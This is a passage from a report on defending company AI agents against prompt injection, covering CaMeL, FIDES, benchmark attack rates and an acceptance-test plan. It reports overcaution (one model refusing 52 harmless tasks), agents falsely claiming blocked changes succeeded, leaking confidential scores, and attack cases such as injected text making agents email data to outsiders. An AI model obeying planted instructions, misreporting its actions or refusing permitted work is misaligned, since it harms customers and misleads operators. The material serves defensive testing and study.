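If the summary contained an image from an outside server, the software could treat loading the image as sending data to the public, and block that too. It would also stop the agent from posting the summary in a chat channel that all 300 staff can read.

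The refusal in step 3 does not depend on the model recognising the attack or on how the attacker worded it. But the agent may still fetch records in step 2 that the summary does not need, so narrow permissions remain useful.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares such rules with a prompt. One rule blocked outgoing email whenever both untrusted input and sensitive data had entered the agent's context. The attack succeeded in all five trials when the only protection was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, and in none of the five with the rule. The difference is large, though five trials are too few to establish a precise rate.

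### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

Once an agent reads even one enquiry, its context is untrusted, which rules out many useful actions. In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to get around this restriction. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores its results in variables, which the privileged model can pass from one tool to another without reading their contents.

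Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes a gap in this pattern and presents a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the gap with a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document, using an address found in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the notes, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the attacker.

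In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, so the address stays tagged as coming from the notes. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks it against a policy, such as one requiring a trusted recipient. If the check fails, the interpreter can ask the user whether to proceed.

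In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan before any tool returns data, so untrusted text cannot add a step to it. That text can still alter the values that pass through the plan. Policies limit where those values may go, so CaMeL's guarantee depends on how well people write those policies.

CaMeL offers stronger protection than a sandbox that only limits which services an agent can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected command can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. But the paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to analyse a program in advance and prove where data can flow.

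### FIDES and what it costs in completed tasks

Microsoft's FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, also uses a quarantined model and variables, but it plans one step at a time. It hides a tool result only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model can therefore read trusted data directly and adjust its plan. It can also read a hidden variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label, and the software may refuse later tool calls.

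FIDES can also let a little untrusted information reach the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if a recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. That answer is unlikely to carry a working injection, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

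Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data does not flow directly into places where an attacker could see it. This property does not cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emailed a customer only when their renewal risk was high, the customer could learn something about that risk from receiving any email. The researchers judged that preventing such inferences would forbid most useful work.

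FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o, an old model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
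|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company that now runs an unprotected agent would instead notice the fall in completed tasks from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. FIDES was only 6.3% behind an ordinary agent when run with the reasoning model o1 and the checks off.

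Better models cannot recover all of the loss, because in some tasks the agent's next step has to depend on the untrusted text. This was true of 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want the agent to do.

### CaMeL when several agents share the work

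Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to these systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL separately to each of three agents. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, and the database contained a planted command.

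The first two agents followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the untrusted database text in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from its user. The messaging agent then added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In the ServiceNow attack, a ticket-sorting agent likewise passed on planted text when it called a more powerful agent.

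Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this in a version called multi-CaMeL. An agent must now send its instructions and any data from tools through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. To compare the versions, they split AgentDojo tasks among several agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
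|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's completion figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which were harmless but which it refused on safety grounds. On a separate benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 88% to 67% and GPT-5.5's from 88% to 82%. Completion rates generally fall less for newer models than for older ones, but the drop is still large enough for employees to notice.

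Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent could not add a step when a lookup revealed that the task needed one. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different period, and the plan continued unchanged.

The GPT-5.5 row is the best argument against these designs. The model resisted every attack without help, so the designs would have reduced the company's completed work by 13 to 21 percentage points with no measured gain in security. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn that adaptive attackers in larger competitions have beaten every leading model tested. Willison objects to relying on a model's success rate, arguing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade" because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

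Losing a sixth of the agent's work may be justified if the agent can read every account and send email, but it isn't if an attack could expose only eight customer records.

None of these tests used policies on data, so the attack success rates reflect only the separation of planning from reading. If a company added such policies, its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

### Later designs and products

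Several 2026 projects try to reduce the overhead of these defences or make them more precise. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a CaMeL plan before any of it runs. It maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. Suppose a plan takes an email address from an enquiry and sends a message to that address. CaMeLoT can reject the plan before fetching the enquiry, then show the privileged model the path that broke the rule so that the model can write a better plan.

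CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval at some point before a particular action. It sometimes rejects a safe plan because its map simplifies loops. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, describes two other systems. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through models as well as code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

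CaMeL also slows the agent down. The 2026 paper on ToolFence, a competing defence, reports that CaMeL was much slower than prompts or filters on AgentDojo, and notes that its programs are longer than an ordinary tool call. The comparison comes from a competitor with an interest in the result, but any system that writes a program and consults a second model will take longer.

Developers can already use FIDES in experimental form. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. GitHub's connector for agents can now label data from public repositories as untrusted and data from private ones as private.

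These are mostly tools for software developers. A company that buys Agentforce or Microsoft 365 Copilot cannot turn on FIDES in those products, but it can use Agent Framework to build its own CRM agent. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub has published figures on attacks stopped or work lost in real deployments.

### What the labels do not protect

Information-flow control limits what an agent can do and where data can go, but it does not ensure that the data is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a co-worker. The quarantined model may follow an instruction in one of the emails to write an empty summary. The plan remains correct and the data goes to the right person, so no check fails, but the co-worker receives nothing useful. At the example company, an enquirer's false claim to have signed a contract could reach the salesperson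 in the same way. The false credit approval in Sadon and colleagues' test is a similar case.

The zero in the FIDES results reflects this limit. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers inspected them and decided none was a real success. They discounted attacks that only altered text, as well as messages that the policy allowed. That is fair for a test of data theft, but some of those results might have satisfied an attacker who wanted to mislead an employee.

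A stricter policy could require everything in an outgoing message to come from trusted people, but the agent could then never send a summary of an outsider's email. Showing the labels in the summary would be more practical, because the salesperson would then know which statements came only from the web form and should be verified.

The labels and policies also have to be right. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain policies, and Willison doubts that most people can do this well. Kolluri and colleagues' two general tests reduce the work, and Microsoft suggests inferring labels from descriptions that tools already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data. A company could also take each record's permitted readers from its CRM permissions, but if those permissions are too broad, the labels will be too.

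Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which makes a forgotten label dangerous. If the example company connected a tool that reads payment references and forgot to label it, the software would trust text from anyone who had paid the company. Microsoft is considering the opposite default. For now, the company can use its inventory of who writes to each source as a checklist and label every row before connecting the agent.

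Labels can also become so restrictive that they block useful work. In Agent Framework, once untrusted text enters the context, everything later in that run counts as untrusted unless someone removes the text. Hiding the text in variables postpones the problem, and yes-or-no answers let some information through. But each answer carries one bit of information, which gives an outsider a small influence over which of its planned actions the agent takes. One answer for each of 25 enquiries adds up to 25 bits. The outsiders still cannot add a new action to the plan.

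CaMeL's software also falls short of its design. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers who found that the interpreter can miss a connection between two values. For example, a program might change a variable only if an enquiry contains a certain word. The variable's final value depends on the enquiry whether or not the word appears, but the interpreter may still mark it as trusted. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault, so its guarantee holds for the design but not yet for every program the software runs.

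### Asking a person to approve

When a check fails, the software can block the call or ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues point to the approval option in answering the complaint that such checks prevent agents from completing some tasks. They argue that, because many ordinary agents already ask for approval before every important action, a comparison is unfair if the ordinary agent is allowed unlimited approvals and FIDES is allowed none.

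In tests with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals to complete AgentDojo tasks. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a check failed, reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%.

The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, runs on FIDES but also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that needs no approval. Prudentia completed 59% of the tasks unaided. With another model, o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% versus 76%).

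This is a good reply for a company that would require approvals anyway, but a less persuasive one for a company that wants its agent to work overnight. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two suits background tasks poorly, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a piece of text instead of an action. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need approval. If the user endorses the email, the software treats it as trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs after one question. But the user also approves any command in the email that they failed to notice. Endorsement is reasonable for a short message from a known colleague that the user has read in full, but a bad idea for a website enquiry or a long attachment.

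Microsoft suggests that a request to approve an email should show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to something they could not read before, in addition to the recipients and the message. In its example policy for Teams, the request identifies the people in the channel who are not yet allowed to see the content.

Ordinary code should assemble this information from the tool call and the labels, because a misled model could describe a theft as a routine update. If the approval prompt left out the details, the user would have no way to tell, as happened with the formulas in Claude for Excel. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the prompt displays, and they leave the design of a safe prompt to future work.

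The evidence is weakest on how often people approve requests without checking them. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on people becoming desensitised to security prompts, but their own tests had no human participants, and they assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail but gives no rate. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, which shows that an expert can make such a mistake but not how often ordinary employees do.

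Even conscientious staff may approve requests carelessly, because attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, an employee who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and may never find out about the exception. Reducing the number of requests gives the employee more time for each one, but does not make attacks more familiar. The company could measure how often staff approve carelessly by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse, such as an email of invented customer data to an unknown address.

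Until it has such a figure, the example company should not rely on approval alone to protect data it could not accept losing. Agent Framework can be set to block a call that fails a check instead of asking for approval. The company could block any attempt to send several customers' records outside the company this way, and keep approval for single emails that an employee can read in a few seconds.

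## Testing whether an agent leaks

An agent can leak even when each of its controls works in isolation, because the controls may share a weakness or leave a gap between them. To find such leaks, a company has to attack a copy of the whole agent. When choosing a model, it will also see attack success rates from vendors and researchers, which it can interpret only if it knows what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

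### What an attack success rate counts

An attack's success rate depends on what the testers count as success. The rate measures leaks if they count only runs in which data, such as a customer list, reached an outsider. The same runs will give a higher rate if they count anything the agent did that the user had not asked for. The rate also depends on the attacker's access, since a tester who can rewrite the description of one of the agent's tools can do more than a stranger who can only submit a web form.

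*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, argues that a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and that testers should state how many attempts each rate is based on. VentureBeat gives an example of two attack success rates that are not comparable. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, roughly a 3.7% attack success rate, after testing it with known attacks. Anthropic reported 31.5% for one of its models in a browser, using an attacker that adapted to the model's responses.

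The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are graded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of text planted in agents' data, grading by a language model gave an average attack success rate of 19.6%, while a rule-based check gave 15.4%. Either figure could be wrong, because a rule misses any leak its author did not foresee and a model can misread a long record of tool calls.

Rashidi's tests showed that an agent can score well by doing little, so an attack success rate should be reported with a measure of useful work, both in normal conditions and under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower attack success rates in *INFUSE*, 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the data contained injections. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a sales team.

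### Old attacks on CRM and finance agents

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that covers 14 kinds of work in more than 50 simulated services, including Salesforce, Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The researchers work at six American universities and Virtue AI, which sells security products for AI systems.

An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times against an agent running on GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, unchanged, against eight other agents. Code checked the simulated systems for the result the attacker wanted, such as data arriving in the attacker's account.

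The table gives results for attacks by an outsider on an honest user, across 150 CRM tasks and 200 finance tasks. "Work completed" comes from separate tasks without an attack.

| Agent software and model | CRM attacks that succeeded | CRM work completed | Finance attacks that succeeded | Finance work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 96.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 72.7% | 40.4% | 97.7% |
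| OpenAI Agents SDK, gpt-oss-120b | 9.3% | 4.2% | 33.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 82.4% | 7.1% | 94.9% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 69.9% | 86.1% | 60.0% | 95.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 32.4% | 75.6% | 15.5% | 96.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 75.2% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.4% | 83.6% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

gpt-oss-120b had the best CRM score in the attack column because it could do almost none of the CRM work. A buyer who looked only at that column would choose an agent that couldn't do the job.

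The two GPT-5.2 rows differ only in the software around the model. With OpenClaw, the CRM rate was 15 points lower than with OpenAI's kit, and the agent completed slightly more CRM work. Chen and colleagues noticed that agents built with the OpenAI and Google kits often carried out a harmful tool call and then refused the request. A grader who read only the final answer would have counted those runs as safe.

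These rates overstate what a stranger with a web form could do. Some of the attacks tampered with tool descriptions or with "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. An outsider can rarely change either. Across all the test's tasks, attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time against the GPT-5.4 agent, while attacks through ordinary data such as emails succeeded 22.2% of the time. The 22.2% figure is the better guide for the example company.

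The GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models in the table all have successors, so the rates are a poor basis for a purchase. The comparisons between kinds of access and between software kits will remain useful.

### Mistakes with and without an attacker

In October, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 newer models three times on each of 41 tasks. They work for Eon, which sells Era, the product they used to simulate the business systems. Their software blocked every change an agent attempted and recorded what the change contained. If an agent tried to send a customer a confidential score, the run counted as a disclosure even though nobody received the score.

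The models gave an answer in 2,304 runs and committed at least one violation in 918 of them, or 40%. False claims, mostly that a blocked change had gone through, made up the largest group (290 runs), so the 40% is not an attack success rate. Agents followed planted text in 266 runs, and all 19 models did so at least once. The planted documents in Confluence, Google Drive and SharePoint each misled the models in about three-quarters of the runs.

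In another 249 runs, agents sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. When a customer asked only about the health of the account, twelve models disclosed its confidential renewal risk score at least once in three runs, and seven did so every time. A company that tests its agent only with injections would miss this kind of leak.

Gemini 4 Argon, Nova Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest violation rates, between 22% and 24% of runs, but they failed at different things. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the first group and 3 in the second. For an agent that reads customer records beside private scores, that difference matters more than the similar overall rates.

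Some tasks had what the researchers call a safe twin, which looked the same except that the requested action was proper. An agent that refused everything would have failed the twins. Models refused the twins in only seven runs, so refusing legitimate requests was a minor problem here. Doing the work badly was a bigger problem, with GPT-6 Astra completing its task correctly in 88 of 123 runs and Nova Pro in 30 of 122.

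Code flagged possible violations and a person made each final decision, which is slower than automatic grading and still involves judgment. After seeing a first version of the results, Sadon and colleagues settled some unclear cases with new rules, which added 33 violating runs across nine models. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate rose from 17% to 22%, enough to change its position in a close ranking. The planted texts were fixed, so the benchmark does not measure how a model would do against someone who kept revising them.

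### Current models and the meaning of k=5

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November, tests the most recent models. PromptArmor, which sells AI security and supplier-risk services, created the attacks by generalising from ones its researchers had found in real products. It inserted them into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems, so the results are not purely leak rates either.

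The table shows ten of the 22 models, with the violation rates from the Eon benchmark for those that appear in both.

| Model | FrontierBreach attack success rate | Eon violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 | 55% |
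| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 51% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 46% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | – |

A newer version of a model can be much better or much worse. Grok improved by 58 points between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did 19 points worse than Kimi K3.

The leaderboard's note "k=5" most likely means that each model ran 42 cases five times, with every run counted. All 22 rates match multiples of 1/210 after rounding, so each model seems to have 210 scored results. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is 5/210, and Grok 4.5's 91.4% is 192/210.

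The same numbers would also fit 210 cases, each counted as a success for the attacker if any of five attempts worked. Then Gemini 4 Carbon's rate for a single attempt would be about 0.5% instead of 2.4%. A buyer who wants to calculate from these rates should ask PromptArmor how it counted successes.

On the likelier reading, the intervals are probably too narrow. They are close to what 210 independent runs would give, which is about ±6.8 points for a rate of 50%. But five runs of the same case tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 42 independent results, and the interval at that rate would be about ±15 points.

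### Why the rankings differ

Of the six models that appear in both benchmarks, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 do better on both than Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. The order within each group differs between the benchmarks, and so do the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5 is 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark and 15 points behind on the other.

Some of this is chance, since the FrontierBreach intervals for the leading models overlap, and Sadon and colleagues say they cannot separate their top four models with three repeats. Much of the rest comes from differences in what each test counts. A model that resists planted commands but tells customers that blocked changes went through would do well in FrontierBreach and badly in the Eon benchmark.

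Settings can also affect a model's results. PromptArmor ran every model with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, at medium. Sadon and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium but GPT-5.6 Sol with no reasoning, so their comparison of the two also compares reasoning settings.

The model testers used to develop their attacks may matter most. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and inserted new injections from an automated attacker. That attacker had trained against Claude models, so the report urges caution in comparing models. An attacker trained on one model family has practice finding that family's weaknesses.

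DTap has the same limitation, since all its attacks first succeeded against GPT-5.1. After a public competition, Gray Swan found that attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, while attacks on the strongest usually worked on the rest. A strong new model can therefore score well on replayed attacks because nobody aimed them at it. A model can also look weak only because the testers worked hardest on it.

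A company can use these rankings to rule out models that do badly in all of them. The rankings are too uncertain to decide between two models near the top, and they don't measure the effect of the company's own permissions or the routes by which data could leave its systems.

### What repeated attempts add up to

An outsider can fill in the example company's web form more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

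1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 91%. The last column below uses 500 attempts because Salesforce accepts 500 web leads a day.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2.4% | 22% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
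| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each enquiry has a 2.4% chance of success, an outsider who sent one every working day would more likely than not succeed within 29 working days, or about six weeks. They would not need to send hundreds in a day, which staff would notice.

The same formula shows that a test with no leaks is only limited evidence of safety. If the company runs 300 attacks on an agent whose true leak rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no leaks is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So if none of the 300 attacks succeeds, the company can rule out only leak rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* attacks without a leak is 3/*n*. A single leak in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

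The company would need 3,000 trials without a leak to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Even then, according to the table, an attacker who tried 500 times would have up to a 39% chance of causing a leak. Testing can show that an agent is unsafe, but a company can't practically run enough trials to show that the agent's model is safe against a persistent attacker.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Both assumptions fail in practice, and the resulting errors can push the estimate up or down.

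Averages hide differences between cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model, and readers can compare these results with the formula's predictions.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted from the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because, as with Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded quickly in some cases and hardly ever in others.

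On the likelier reading of k=5, five attempts per case, Gemini 4 Carbon's five successes in FrontierBreach might all have come from one case out of 42. A hundred attempts at every case would then still break only that one, and the overall rate would stay at 2.4% instead of rising to 91%. But for a company whose daily work resembled that case, the rate would be 100%. A company should therefore look at the results for each case before the average.

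Attackers who learn from failure cause the opposite error, making the estimated limit too low. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. By the rule of thumb, 720 clean runs put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular agent, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The 0.4% limit was correct only for attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack was different.

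Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated, and that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. If 300 test texts reword ten ideas, the company has learned how its agent responds to only those ten.

Some test attacks can make an agent more wary of others. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the file never leaked. But the agent processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Irarrázaval then changed the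 setup so that the agent read each email in a fresh context.

An agent at work would receive one planted enquiry among two dozen genuine ones, with no such warning. The public test also had a single goal, and Irarrázaval had told the agent not to answer emails. The test is good evidence about that setup, but VentureBeat's figures show the same model doing far worse when it operates software through a screen, so the result depends heavily on the task.

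### An acceptance test for the example company

The company can run the following test before the agent handles real data. The numbers are examples.

1. **Write down what would count as failure.** For the morning summary, the company might reject any setup in which one customer's data reaches an outsider or another customer, or in which the agent completes fewer than 90% of its ordinary tasks. If the company sets the limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to fit them to the agent.

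2. **Build an isolated copy.** The copy should have the same model version, system prompt, permissions, filters and tools as the real agent, but invented customers, invoices and messages. Its emails and web requests should go only to test servers the company owns, with no connection to real systems. Each private field should hold a value that appears nowhere else, so that a search of the servers' logs can find it.

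3. **Test the controls without the model.** A tester makes the worst tool calls an attacker could want, such as a query for all 12,000 accounts or an email of records to an unknown address, using the agent's own credentials. Whatever gets through would also get through if the model were completely misled. This takes an afternoon, needs no attack texts, and gives an answer that will not change with the wording of an injection.

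4. **Run ordinary work.** The company gives the agent typical requests with no attack, including safe twins such as a salesperson's request to email a customer their own invoice. It should also include honest questions whose answers sit beside a confidential field, like the question about account health that led to so many disclosures in the Eon benchmark.

5. **Run published attacks.** DTap is open source and already simulates Salesforce, Gmail and Slack. Gray Swan has released scenarios, a judging system and a sample of attacks. The company could put 12 cases in each of the five sources in its inventory that contain untrusted text, and run every case five times in a fresh context, for 300 runs.

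6. **Grade from the logs.** Code searches the test servers and the record of tool calls for the private values, and a person reads every flagged run and a sample of the others. The agent's own account of what it did is not evidence. The log should also show whether the agent read the planted text at all, because a run in which it never did says nothing about its resistance.

The company also needs to know that its test can detect a leak. Gray Swan's release includes 95 attacks that worked on an open model, Qwen-3-VL-235B, but on no closed model. They are of little use for judging a closed model, but they are a good way to check the test. If the company runs them on the copy with Qwen as the model and the other controls off, and still records no leaks, the fault is probably in the test.

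Suppose the agent passes with no leaks in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the leak rate is 1%. If the five runs of each case always end the same way, the company has only 60 independent results, and the limit is about 5%. The company should plan for 5%. At that rate, an outsider who sent 14 enquiries could have an even chance of causing a leak. Whether the company can accept that risk depends on what got through in step 3. If every account got through, the company should narrow the permissions and start again, however well the model did.

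Model developers are also most likely to have trained against published attacks, so an agent that passes these tests may still leak data when an attack is designed for it. An agent that fails them is not ready for use. If an agent can reach a lot of data and send it out, the company should hire specialists to attack the copy, adapting their methods to how it responds. They should report how many attempts they made, how many distinct methods they used and which cases led to a leak.

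The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, system prompt, permissions or connectors, or adds a field that outsiders can fill in. A new connector needs its own cases in step 5 and its own tool calls in step 3. Keeping most of the old cases makes the results comparable, and replacing some each time reduces the risk of tuning the agent to a familiar set. Suppliers sometimes update a model or product without telling customers, so the company should also run a short version of the test on a schedule, such as once a week.

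## Detecting a leak and responding to it

A company that tests its agent thoroughly may still lose data to an attack its tests didn't cover. It can limit the harm only if it notices the leak and can work out what happened.

### Evidence of real attacks

In August 2026, news outlets reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) credits the finding to the security firm Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain planted text, and some of the samples are written to obtain financial data.

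Proofpoint calls the methods experimental, doubts that agents would act on one of the PDF samples, and names no victims. It says most reporting on prompt injection so far has come from research and speculation. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

Google searched for attacks on the public web, using an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software picked out pages containing common injection phrases, a model judged the intent of each one, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or notices telling agents to keep away. A few aimed to steal data, but they were crude. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive does not cover email or CRM records, where an attacker seeking a company's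 data would be more likely to plant text. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

In one case, the planted text came from a supplier. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), error messages from Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained instructions for AI agents to hand over the user's login name, the agent's instructions and other details. Alibaba Cloud said it was trying to detect automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer who found the messages did not supply any of the requested information, and the company has not said whether it received data from anyone else. Few companies would think to list a cloud provider's error messages in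 an inventory of untrusted text.

Incident databases can overstate how much harm has occurred. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes Capsule's findings as "exploited in practice" but names no victim. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) likewise treats a disclosure by researchers as an incident that caused harm. Both entries were written by AI.

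Some real thefts involved AI agents but no injection. In August 2025, thieves used login tokens stolen from a chat agent called Drift to copy Salesforce data from hundreds of companies, so they did not need to mislead a model. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent was allegedly the intruder.

None of these reports identifies a company that lost customer records, financial data or internal messages to an injection. If such thefts were common, some victims would probably have found their data for sale or received a ransom demand, so the lack of cases is some evidence that the thefts are rare. It is much weaker evidence about quiet thefts from a single company, which the victim might never notice. It is also a poor guide to next year, because criminals can now rent the tools.

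### Why a leak is hard to notice

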